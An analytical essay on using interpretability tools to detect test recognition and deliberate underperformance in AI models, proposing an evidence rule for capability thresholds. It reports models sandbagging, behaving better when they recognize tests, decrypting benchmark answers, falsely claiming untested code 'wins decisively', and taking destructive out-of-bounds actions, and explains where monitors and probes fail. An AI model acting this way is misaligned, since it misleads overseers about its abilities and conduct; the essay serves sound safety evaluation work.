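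A probe's score needs a cut-off before it can count as a positive result. One approach is to run the probe on ordinary prompts that were not used to fit it, and to set the cut-off so that only 1 percent of them score higher. Cardiologists set the limit for troponin in the same way, using healthy people. The choice of reference group matters in both cases. A probe whose cut-off was set on casual chat, for example, may raise many false alarms on computer code.

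Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. A probe with a respectable AUROC can still miss most positive cases at a strict cut-off. The table assumes that the scores of positive and negative examples are normally distributed with the same spread.

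| AUROC | Cases caught if 1% of ordinary prompts raise a false alarm | Cases caught if 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6% | 29% |
| 0.86 | 21% | 60% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 95% |

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes for test recognition in six models. The researchers paired prompts from real conversations with prompts from three benchmarks, including school mathematics problems, and looked for the direction that best separated the two groups. The best probe in each model had an AUROC above 0.7. The models' written answers contained far less evidence of test recognition. Another AI model gave at least 93.9 percent of the answers the lowest possible score for awareness of a test, and its scores barely correlated with the probes'.

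But a mathematics exercise looks different from a chat, so a probe could have learned only what exam questions look like. The separation already existed in a model that had not been trained as an assistant, which fits that simpler reading. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) swapped the formats so that style no longer revealed which prompts were tests. The models' apparent ability to recognize tests mostly disappeared, with a best AUROC of 0.622. In a separate check, a neutral rewording of the questions broke recognition in 13 of 36 models. A probe fitted to the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 after the rewording, so the information was still inside the models even when their answers no longer reflected it.

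A probe's result is more credible if it holds up on prompts that differ in style from the probe's training examples. Even then, the probe may be detecting information that the model does not use.

### Features and circuits

A probe can find only what researchers have thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is an additional network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a very long list. In a common version, training minimizes this quantity:

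Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The original activation is x, and x̂ is the copy rebuilt from the features. The first term penalizes differences between the two, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between these penalties. The result is a short list of active features for each token. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and name the feature accordingly.

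*White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives examples of such names, including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass". (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.) Each name is only a hypothesis. A feature for manipulation might be active because the model is manipulating someone, or because it is summarizing a novel about a con artist. The name gains support if it predicts which new texts will activate the feature, and if strengthening or weakening the feature changes the model's behavior as expected. Anthropic mathematically estimated each feature's effect on the output to pick out the most influential ones.

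Circuit analysis examines how features combine to produce an answer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky and Chlenski) describes it as a search for the small part of a model responsible for a specific behavior. Ordinary sparse autoencoders make this difficult because each feature mixes the activity of many neurons. A transcoder avoids the problem by approximating a whole step of the model's computation in a sparser form whose parts are easier to trace.

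Interpretability tools can produce an attribution graph for a single prompt, which shows features as points and their estimated influence on one another as arrows. In a simple example from Anthropic researchers in 2025, a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph ran from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". The researchers checked the graph by replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. A graph of a model designing an experiment would be far larger and would still describe only one attempt at one task. An attribution graph can show how a model reached an answer, but a developer who has seen the model answer correctly already knows it is capable of doing so.

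### Explanations in words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a newer tool that recent Claude system cards use. One copy of the model describes an activation in ordinary English. A second copy reconstructs the activation from that description alone, and training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. Anthropic reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible.

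The rebuilding step stands in for a reference standard, which doesn't exist because nobody knows what an activation "really" means. It is a poor substitute. In a 2026 experiment, researchers started the training from deliberately implausible descriptions, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. The finished tool rebuilt activations almost as well as a normally trained one, although 99.3 percent of its statements were still implausible. Even with a normal start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during training. If the result holds for the largest models, an accurate rebuild is very weak evidence that a description is true, and each description needs other evidence to support it.

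### Adding or removing a direction

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by changing the activation while the model runs. If v is a direction of length 1 and α is the strength of the push:

Adding: h′ = h + αv

Removing: h′ = h − (h · v)v

Removing the direction (1, 0) from an activation of (3, 4) gives (0, 4). The experiment runs a set of prompts with and without the change and measures the difference in the model's behavior. A convincing result needs a control, because a strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. Changes of the same size in random directions should have little effect.

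*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that adding the test-recognition direction made models talk about tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction therefore affects what they write, but this experiment can't show whether unmodified models use it to decide how well to perform.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* also looked at other behavior. Pushing a single layer had almost no effect. Pushing several layers of a model with 8 billion parameters changed its results on three tasks, while random directions had no effect. On one task the model started labelling every ordinary prompt as a test, so the push hadn't made it better at recognizing tests. On a set of harmful requests, a push towards "evaluation" made the model comply more often, by about 7.5 percentage points, and a push towards "deployment" made it comply less often by a similar amount.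 A developer who finds signs of test recognition therefore can't assume that the model's true behavior is worse than its test results.

Removing the signs of test recognition and repeating the test is probably the most direct way to find out whether recognition distorted the result. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. The method depends on finding the right direction first. If researchers remove only part of what the model uses to recognize the test, unchanged behavior could mean that recognition had no effect or that the removal failed.

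Adding random noise to a model's parameters normally lowers its test score, so a higher score suggests that the model had been performing below its ability. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites 2024 research that recovered hidden abilities this way.

### Audits of models made to underperform

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. Some patients do something similar when they exaggerate memory problems, for example to win compensation. To detect this, doctors use tests in which guessing alone would give a predictable score. On 100 questions with four choices each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. Someone who gets only 5 right must know many of the answers and be avoiding them, because a score that low is more than four standard deviations below chance.

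*Below-Chance Blindness* applied a medical test for faking, which looks for scores below chance, to small language models instructed to do badly. The models did not systematically avoid the correct answers, so the test could not be relied on to expose them. This is evidence against using answers alone to detect deliberate underperformance, at least in small models, and one reason to examine a model's internals.

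Detecting an ability that a model has been trained to hide is a harder problem, but researchers can create a reference standard for it, which was never possible for Marfan syndrome. They train some models to underperform and leave others to perform normally, so they know which are which. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a "red team" prepared the models and a "blue team" had to identify those trained to underperform, using transcripts, internal activity or further training.

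Reading transcripts failed when the underperforming models imitated honest mistakes and didn't mention underperforming in their written reasoning. Probes did relatively well, but the red team planted behaviors that caused false positives. The blue team also struggled to choose suitable comparison data, validate the probes, and explain what they had detected. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature that was relatively active in the underperforming models during evaluations. However, the researchers could compare those models with the original Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, while a developer who suspects a new model of underperforming has no honest original to compare it with.

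Further training worked best. If a little training on a task sharply raises a model's score, the model probably already had the ability. But models that were not underperforming on purpose sometimes improved by similar amounts, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been doing so. The study therefore recommends trying to draw out a model's full ability, whatever the reason for the shortfall.

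That advice suits capability thresholds. If a model's score on a dangerous task rises from 40 to 70 percent after brief training, the developer should use the higher score to judge what the model can do, whatever its motive for the lower one. That motive still matters for deciding whether to trust the model.

The exercise is limited as a reference standard because a planted habit may leave clearer or fainter internal traces than one that arises in ordinary training. The error rates could therefore be quite different for models without planted habits.

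### Signs of test recognition in Claude models

Recognizing a test can raise a model's score as well as lower it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anyone who read the score that way in those cases would have credited the model with the wrong skill, though arguably without underestimating its skill overall.

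A developer also cannot rely on what a model writes about being tested. In its assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes a model that repeatedly stated it was in a simulation, even though the environment clearly showed that it was on the real internet and the model's actions were consistent with it knowing this.

Anthropic now uses interpretability tools to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. An AI investigator uses these tools to examine each transcript from a large set of simulated conversations, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect this recognition to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the results for four recent models.

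| Model | Transcripts with a score of 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The post mainly criticizes Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of recognition's effect on the model's behavior. This criticism is fair, because the assessment is still sound if 43 percent of the conversations triggered recognition but the model would have acted almost identically anyway, and unsound if recognition turned bad behavior into good behavior in even a tenth of them. The percentages are also shares of transcripts above a judge's cut-off, so a reader who doesn't know how often the judge is wrong cannot convert them into a share of distorted tests.

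A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced cheating from 34 to 7 percent of attempts for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The post calls its findings "very tentative", and they come from a single artificial environment. They also concern willingness to cheat rather than ability, so they give more reason to doubt tests of conduct than tests of skill.

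Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, draws a similar distinction from the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the coding exercises most open to cheating, about 24 percent of training episodes contained hidden signs that the model was taking a grader into account. According to the blog, this affected how the model presented its work but not the code.

### False alarms when the trait is rare

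Suppose that one model in 100 deliberately underperforms on dangerous-capability tests, and that a tool detects 90 percent of those models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. If developers used it on 2,000 models, the results would look like this:

| | Underperforming | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 99 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 1,881 |

Only 18 of the 117 flagged models, or 15 percent, would actually be underperforming. Running a second tool with the same error rates on just the flagged models would leave about 21 flagged, 16 of them correctly. That improvement depends on the two tools making unrelated mistakes. If an unusual style of answering misleads both, the second result adds little, just as a tall build adds little evidence of Marfan syndrome in someone from a tall family.

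The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how common the trait is. If one model in ten underperformed, the same tool would be right for 67 percent of the models it flagged. A developer with one new model and one positive result could reasonably put the chance of a real problem at 15 or 67 percent, depending on how common they assume the trait is, which the tool cannot measure. Either figure would justify more tests, but not an announcement that the model had been hiding a dangerous ability.

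In the table, a clean result changes little because underperformance was already unlikely. It lowers the chance from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent, and the reduction would be smaller if the tool's 90 percent detection rate came from planted cases that were unusually easy to find.

### Where developers already use the tools

Anthropic uses interpretability mostly to judge how its models behave. *Section 4b*, a second summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts during training and looked for features linked to deception, recognizing tests and other concepts. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware the actions were out of bounds.

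Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives a detailed example of such evidence. Researchers applied natural language autoencoders to transcripts that earlier monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot of the model. In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version "wins decisively" in test runs. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". The conversation had no tools for running code, so anyone reading the transcript could tell that the report was false. The descriptions add evidence that the model was not simply confused.

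Another transcript covered months of simulated conversations with a user who had become emotionally dependent on the model. The model behaved well, encouraging the user to turn to friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the descriptions repeatedly referred to scoring and evaluation. The researchers also found other cases where the model apparently took a request as a test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Anthropic did not consider any of these patterns a sign of significant misalignment.

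The same card's most important check for capability thresholds, a search for deliberate underperformance (sandbagging), did not use interpretability. Anthropic had an AI grader read 500 transcripts from chemical and biological evaluations and 300 from cybersecurity evaluations, and none scored more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. Anthropic calls this audit "lightweight". If one in 1,000 chemical and biological transcripts contained sandbagging, a sample of 500 would have a 61 percent chance of including none, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that reading transcripts is ineffective when a model hides the behavior well. The card also ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which further weakens this kind of check.

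The safety argument in the August risk report relies partly on a related judgement, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to act against their developer without detection). Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that these capabilities may be stronger, and test recognition more common, than it believes.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes interpretability in the planned response to models that cross the AI research threshold, but not in the threshold itself. The policy also recommends that developers with such models allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. This warning applies to interpretability too, because in the September assessment a Claude model examined the internal readings and Claude grouped the findings before humans reviewed them. A tendency to judge other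 Claude models leniently could bias the results, although Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for this tendency and found a shift of only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale.

### How much weight the evidence can bear

Dario Amodei set out the optimistic case in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared the long-term goal to a brain scan that could reveal a model's hidden flaws, and expected such scans to become important to how developers test their most capable models. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

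Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied to hopes of this kind a few weeks later in a post called *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that the tools have some use but are imprecise, that failing to find deception does not show there is none, and that developers should treat interpretability as one layer of defence among several. He was no more confident that behavioral tests alone would be reliable.

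In early 2025 it was uncertain whether interpretability would be practical for assessing the largest models before release. By late 2026 Anthropic regularly included it in its system cards, and had used it to detect cases where models recognized that they were being tested but didn't mention this in their written reasoning. A developer that relied on the written reasoning alone would have underestimated the problem.

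The evidence better supports Nanda's caution on reliability. The blue team's probes raised false alarms when an opponent tried to cause them, and natural language autoencoders can rebuild activations accurately from descriptions that are mostly implausible. These are problems with the tools' basic accuracy, and Anthropic's target is about a year away. More computing power may not fix them, since a larger autoencoder would still have no reference standard for checking its descriptions.

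The disagreement matters less for a positive finding that researchers can confirm in another way. If a probe suggests that a model is holding back, and further training then raises its score, the developer has learned something about the model's ability even if the probe was right by luck. A negative finding has no such confirmation, so a developer arguing that a model is safely below a threshold because its internal activity shows no sign of a hidden ability needs to know how often the tool misses one. So far, the best estimates come from models that researchers altered themselves.

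## Revising a capability threshold when interpretability evidence arrives

Suppose that Anthropic wanted interpretability findings to count when it decides whether a model has crossed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The Marfan panels had to make a similar decision about the FBN1 gene test, and their experience suggests a procedure with seven steps:

1. Name the failure in the present evidence rule.
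2. Keep the threshold fixed while the evidence rule changes.
3. Set a standard for admitting an internal finding.
4. Choose the role that an admitted finding will play.
5. Apply the old and new rules to earlier models, and publish every reclassification.
6. Create a provisional category with a date for retesting.
7. Have outsiders review the change.

The procedure and the sample rule below are an original construction, and Anthropic has not adopted either of them.

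### Naming the failure

The threshold now concerns a model that could replace one of a few hundred leading specialists. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used an earlier wording of the threshold and assessed Claude Opus 4.6 with seven kinds of evidence. The evidence was mixed, as four of the seven kinds show.

| Evaluation | Result | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on the creative engineering of harmless organisms | 0.60 | 0.14 for people with PhDs |
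| Difficult analysis of biological data | 0.62 | 0.57 for people |
| Trial in which PhD-level experts planned laboratory work on a difficult virus | 5.6 critical errors on average | An average of 1.8 or more rules the ability out |
| Two days of conversation with a specialist | Fast and wide-ranging, but not consistently original | None |

Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold and that the risk was low, "but with substantial uncertainty". Because the model beat people on the quick tests, the case for low risk depended mostly on its failures in the longer exercises.

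This evidence has two weaknesses. First, nobody knows how the scores relate to the threshold. Anthropic called that relation unclear for the creative engineering questions, and had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help from AI would matter most. Second, a model that deliberately did badly in the longer exercises would produce the same results as one that lacked the ability.

Interpretability could help with models that fail tests on purpose, but it can't establish what score indicates that a model is dangerous, just as sequencing FBN1 could not establish how wide an aorta has to be before it is likely to tear. If a developer doesn't say which of these two problems it is fixing, people may think it has fixed both.

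The 1996 panel could point to relatives whom doctors had wrongly diagnosed. Anthropic has no comparable case. Its September audit found no sign of deliberate underperformance in 500 chemical and biological transcripts, although the method was weak. Anthropic would therefore be guarding against a failure that researchers have produced on purpose in other models but have not observed here. I would not want a developer to wait for a real case before acting, but the lack of one is a reason to start with a limited change.

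### Keeping the threshold fixed

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might limit how much an AI system may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. Interpretability can't determine how much risk is acceptable, so a better interpretability tool is no reason to change a risk threshold.

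The Marfan precedent is a poor guide at this step because the 2010 revision simultaneously gave the gene test more weight and tied the diagnosis more closely to danger in the aorta. That made the lost diagnoses in Faivre's study hard to interpret. Anthropic's version 3.4 similarly changed both the AI research threshold and the evidence for it in one edit.

A developer can avoid the problem by publishing the two kinds of change as separate versions. If the threshold is badly worded, correcting it can usually wait the few months it would take to compare evidence rules.

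### A standard for internal findings

The 2010 criteria count only causal FBN1 variants, and a developer needs an equivalent standard. In the sample rule, a "confirmed internal finding" is a reading which indicates that the model held back its ability during an evaluation. It has to meet four conditions:

1. The researchers fixed the tool's cut-off before they examined the model, and they have published the tool's error rates on models whose hidden abilities were known.
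2. The reading persists when they rewrite the prompts in a different style.
3. Altering the internal activity behind the reading changes the model's behavior as predicted, while random changes of the same size do not.
4. The developer has not used the tool's readings to train the model.

Under the 2010 list, an FBN1 variant can qualify on any one of four grounds. The sample rule requires all four of its conditions because researchers understand interpretability tools much less well than sequencing. A finding that fails any condition does not count, much like a variant of uncertain significance, but the developer still has to investigate it.

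The fourth condition deals with the most obvious difference between the two cases, which is that a model, unlike a gene, may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic warns that AI may "increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Training can make this worse, because if a developer rewards a model for reassuring readings, the model may learn to produce them while still holding back.

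The best reply is that a developer can keep some tools out of training and use them only for assessment, as a school keeps its exam questions secret. It can also study how a model reacts to being tested by running identical copies with and without signs of a test, which no doctor can do with a patient. This reply is only partly convincing, because a capable model might still learn about the tools from published research, and outsiders cannot easily check what a developer did in training.

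Evaluators can at least ask developers whether interpretability readings influenced training. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered during METR's assessment of GPT-5, and this question would fit on such a list. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements were not misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, and the review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. That kind of evidence is worth collecting alongside interpretability readings because it can fail for different reasons.

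### Choosing the role of a finding

Medicine offers an example of each role that an admitted finding could play.

| Role | Medical example | Effect on the weapons threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Required | A causal FBN1 variant, for the first case in a family under GeneReviews | A model that the tool missed could never count as having crossed |
| Sufficient | An abnormal amyloid test, for the Alzheimer's Association | A model could cross without showing any skill in biology |
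| One finding among several | A causal FBN1 variant in the 2010 criteria | A finding could decide a borderline case |
| Trigger for more testing | Suggestive signs in a child, which lead to yearly heart scans | A finding would lead to another test, and that result would count |

For now, an interpretability finding should be neither required nor sufficient for concluding that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Researchers do not know how often the tools miss abilities that arose in ordinary training, so requiring a finding could exempt a dangerous model. Treating a finding as sufficient would make even less sense, because evidence that a model is holding something back does not show that it could replace a weapons specialist.

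The two cases also differ because researchers knew by 1996 that changes in FBN1 cause Marfan syndrome, but nobody has shown that a particular pattern of internal activity gives a model the ability to design a weapon. A developer doesn't need to know this to use an interpretability reading as a trigger for more testing, because it relies on the later test and not on the reading. In 2024, Anthropic similarly turned its autonomy threshold into a checkpoint for further evaluation.

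A confirmed finding can reasonably decide a borderline case, because the third condition for confirmation provides some causal evidence about the model, though only about why it performed as it did. A clean reading should not move a model into a milder category, for the same reason that the 1996 panel did not let a negative gene test rule out Marfan syndrome.

### A sample rule

The rule divides behavioural results into three levels. A result is low if it meets the developer's published criterion for ruling the ability out. It is high if independent specialists judge that the model did the part of the work that would otherwise need the rare expert. Anything between the two is borderline. The developer must state beforehand which evaluations count and how it will combine them.

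The relevant score is the model's best after the developer has tried brief further training and has repeated the evaluation while suppressing internal signs of test recognition. Anthropic has already tried something similar. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, it ran evaluations with those signs suppressed, including a test of biology knowledge. Further training also matters because Anthropic had removed some dangerous material from the model's training data and thought that someone with a stolen copy could plausibly undo the effect.

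A "predecessor" is an earlier model that the developer trained further to make the present one. It counts only if it crossed the threshold on its own results, under rule 1 or 2. This copies the requirement that a relative with Marfan syndrome must have qualified independently.

| Rule | Predecessor crossed? | Findings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes or no | High best score | Crossed* |
| 2 | No | Borderline best score AND confirmed internal finding | Crossed* |
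| 3 | No | Borderline best score, no confirmed finding | Potentially crossed |
| 4 | No | Low best score AND confirmed internal finding | Potentially crossed |
| 5 | No | Low best score, no confirmed finding | Not crossed |
| 6 | Yes | Borderline best score | Crossed* |
| 7 | Yes | Low best score | Potentially crossed |

*Caveat: unless the developer shows that the model got its result in some other way, for example by having seen the answers in training.

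The caveat corresponds to the one about similar diseases in the 2010 criteria. Loeys and colleagues noted there that other conditions and genes "will emerge with time", and developers will probably discover other misleading ways to get a high score.

The trial that averaged 5.6 critical errors would give Opus 4.6 a low score on that evaluation. If the other evaluations that counted were also low and no finding was confirmed, rule 5 would apply, and its result would match Anthropic's conclusion. But if a tool had revealed that the model recognized the test, and suppressing that recognition had cut the average to 1.5 errors, the trial would no longer rule the ability out. The score would then be borderline, and rule 3 would classify the model as potentially crossed.

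The confirmed finding in rules 2 and 4 has to come from the run that produced the best score. Applying rule 2 to the original finding and the new score would count that finding twice, once for prompting the retest and again for interpreting its result. If the model still seems to be holding back in the best-scoring run, the score probably understates its ability. If it doesn't, the developer can treat the score as a roughly accurate measure of that ability.

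### When the two kinds of evidence disagree

Rule 4 covers an awkward combination, a reassuring score and a worrying internal finding. A likelihood ratio gives one way to combine them. It states how many times more often a result occurs in models that have the ability than in models that lack it:

Odds after both results = odds before × ratio for the score × ratio for the finding

Suppose the developer starts with a 10 percent chance that the model has the ability, or odds of 1 to 9. A low score has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, and the internal finding has a ratio of 4. The odds become 1/9 × 0.3 × 4, or about 0.13, which is a probability of about 12 percent. All these figures are invented, and the ratio for the internal finding is especially uncertain.

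| Ratio for the internal finding | Probability after the low score and the finding |
|---|---|
| No finding considered | 3% |
| 1.5 | 5% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 8 | 21% |

With a ratio of 4, the two results almost cancel, so the developer's final estimate is close to its first guess. A first guess of 2 percent would become 2.4 percent, and one of 30 percent would become 34 percent.

Doctors don't have to guess the probability of Marfan syndrome before further tests, because they can score a patient's signs. *Perspectives on the revised Ghent criteria for the diagnosis of Marfan syndrome* describes a screening tool that gives 4 points for a displaced lens, 2 for a family history and 1 for each of five other signs. A total of 1 or less suggests a low probability, and a total above 3.5 suggests a high one. No AI developer has a population of earlier models from which to build such a scale for weapons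 ability.

The multiplication also assumes that the score and the finding are independent among models that have the ability and among models that lack it, which may well be false. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 100 have the ability. Thirty of those 100 and all 900 others score low, which gives the ratio of 0.3. The tool flags 40 of the 100 able models and 90 of the 900 others, which gives the ratio of 4. The answer still depends on how many of the 40 flagged able models are among the 30 that score low.

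| Which able models the tool flags | Able models that score low and are flagged | Other models that score low and are flagged | Chance that such a model has the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 40 | 12 of 30 | 90 of 900 | 12% |
| Mostly the ones that hold back | 27 of 30 | 90 of 900 | 23% |
| Mostly the ones that do not hide anything | 3 of 30 | 90 of 900 | 3% |

A developer would hope for the middle row from a tool designed to detect holding back. The last row could arise if the models that are good at fooling the evaluation are also good at fooling the tool. The finding then adds nothing, because the low score alone already gave 3 percent. The two likelihood ratios, measured separately, are the same in every row, so a reader could not tell from the published ratios which row applies.

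A developer can fix this by measuring the tool's error rates among models that have already scored low. In the table, the ratio for the finding in that group is 4, 9 or 1. A developer that lacks this figure should not quote 12 percent as a measurement. It can still report that the evidence conflicts and that the model needs another test, which is the result under rule 4 and requires no calculation.

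### Running both rules on earlier models

Before adopting the new rule, the developer should apply both it and the old rule to every earlier model it can still run, and publish a table of the results. For each model whose classification changes, the developer should explain whether the cause was a confirmed finding, a higher score after further training, or a different version of the tool. Using one version throughout would avoid the problem seen with aortic Z-scores, where a change of formula altered diagnoses even though the criteria stayed the same.

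This will take new work, since developers do not give every model the same tests. In Anthropic's February table, the result for one set of bioinformatics tasks came from Claude Opus 4.5, because the company had not run those tasks on Opus 4.6.

There is also a shortage of models. The German comparison of the Ghent criteria covered 300 patients and the French-led one over 1,000, whereas a developer might have a dozen usable models. If none of n cases changes category, the highest reclassification rate r that is still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, comes from:

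(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

r is about 1 percent for 300 patients and 22 percent for 12 models. Even 22 percent is too optimistic, because models from one company share data and training methods, much as relatives share genes. A table with no reclassifications would therefore be weak evidence that the new rule will behave like the old one.

Developers have an advantage that partly makes up for this, because they can create models with a known hidden ability and so check for errors instead of only counting changes. If a tool detected 29 such models in a row, the developer could be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 10 percent of models of that kind. The figure may not apply to other models, since planted habits may be easier to detect than natural ones. Twenty-nine models made with small variations on one method of hiding an ability would also be much weaker evidence than 29 made with different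 methods.

The 2015 review advises against revisions that greatly change who is diagnosed with Marfan syndrome. I would apply that advice more loosely to capability thresholds, because patients build their lives around a diagnosis and models have no comparable stake in how they are classified. If a new rule reclassifies many models, the developer should check it for mistakes. If it finds none, the old rule was probably wrong.

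### A provisional category with a deadline

AI developers have already used a category like "potential Marfan syndrome". Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company calling this a "precautionary and provisional action".

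Nine months later, the February risk report still described the models under those protections as ones that "potentially do meet" the threshold for known weapons. This did little harm because the protections stayed in place, but it shows how easily a provisional status can last when nobody has set an end date. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy with a similar gap. That policy promised a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, but left their thresholds to "a future iteration of this policy".

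The sample rule would require the retest by the next risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Until then, a model that may have crossed the threshold would get the protections meant for one that had. If the developer missed the deadline, it would have to treat the model as having crossed. A deadline matters more here than in medicine because a developer controls when the evidence about its model appears, whereas a child's aorta grows whether or not anyone schedules a scan.

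A finished model does not change, but retesting it can still give a different result because researchers may have found better ways to draw out its abilities or learned that the original reading was a false alarm.

These protections can also harm users. Anthropic warned in February that blocking every use relevant to new weapons could hold back beneficial research in the life sciences. A biologist who can't get the model to answer harmless questions for six months is somewhat like a child kept out of sport by a mistaken diagnosis. So the deadline protects users as well as the public, provided the developer lifts the restrictions when the retest clears the model.

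The difference in pace is a more serious objection to copying the Marfan panels. Their three sets of criteria spanned 24 years, while Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three. The 2010 criteria took longer to go from the panel's meeting to publication than Anthropic took to issue all nine versions. A developer working at that panel's speed would finish its rule long after the models it was written for had gone out of use.

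The seven Marfan rules have stayed the same since 2010, but geneticists changed the standards for a causal variant in 2015, 2022 and 2024. A developer could likewise keep its table of rules stable and list the accepted tools, cut-offs and error rates in an annex that it updates as often as necessary. This would also address Anthropic's complaint in 2024 that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

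A developer could reclassify a model by adjusting a cut-off in the annex, without changing the main rule. Every change to the annex should therefore come with a new comparison on earlier models, even a short one.

### Who checks the developer

The Marfan panel wrote rules for doctors and patients everywhere, and its members had little to gain commercially from a lenient definition. By contrast, a developer that revises its evidence rule decides how strict its own obligations will be. According to GovAI, the commitment that Anthropic withdrew in 2026 began as a promise to pause if adequate protections were not ready before its models reached the next level.

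Publishing the reasons for a change may not be enough. In a commentary on the August risk report, Zvi Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Risk Report*) complains that the company concedes versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. One of his headings describes the rules as "serious but not literal". If he is right, the company could accept an outside critic's argument and still make the same decision.

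One reply is to treat stricter and more lenient changes differently. If the comparison on earlier models shows that the new evidence rule would move some of them into a stricter category and none into a milder one, the rule can take effect at once. If it would move any model into a milder category, the rule would have to wait until outsiders had published a review. The developer could still choose a lenient rule, but only after others had seen which models it would affect. This wouldn't catch a rule that looks harmless on earlier models but favors the next one, so the reviewers should also consider hypothetical cases near the boundary.

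Anthropic's policy already contains much of what such a review needs. Reviewers under the policy should understand how evaluations can mislead, have no financial interest in the company, and have reasons to be candid. The full process is rarely required, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request it for any section of a risk report, including a section on policy changes such as the one in the August report. The trust could therefore send a new evidence rule to outside reviewers without a policy amendment, as long as Anthropic described the rule in such a section. The policy allows the review to remain private, but the trust should insist that it be made public.

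The terms of access also matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For its November review of the section on automated research, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Readers need at least this information to judge a review of a new evidence rule.

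Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report and call their review relatively lightweight. Neither reading a report nor the review by Claude that Anthropic included in the August report would be enough to check an interpretability tool. The reviewers should prepare some of the test models themselves, hide an ability in a few of them, and ask the developer's staff to identify those few. That way, people who are not bound by the developer's rule would measure the tool's error rates.
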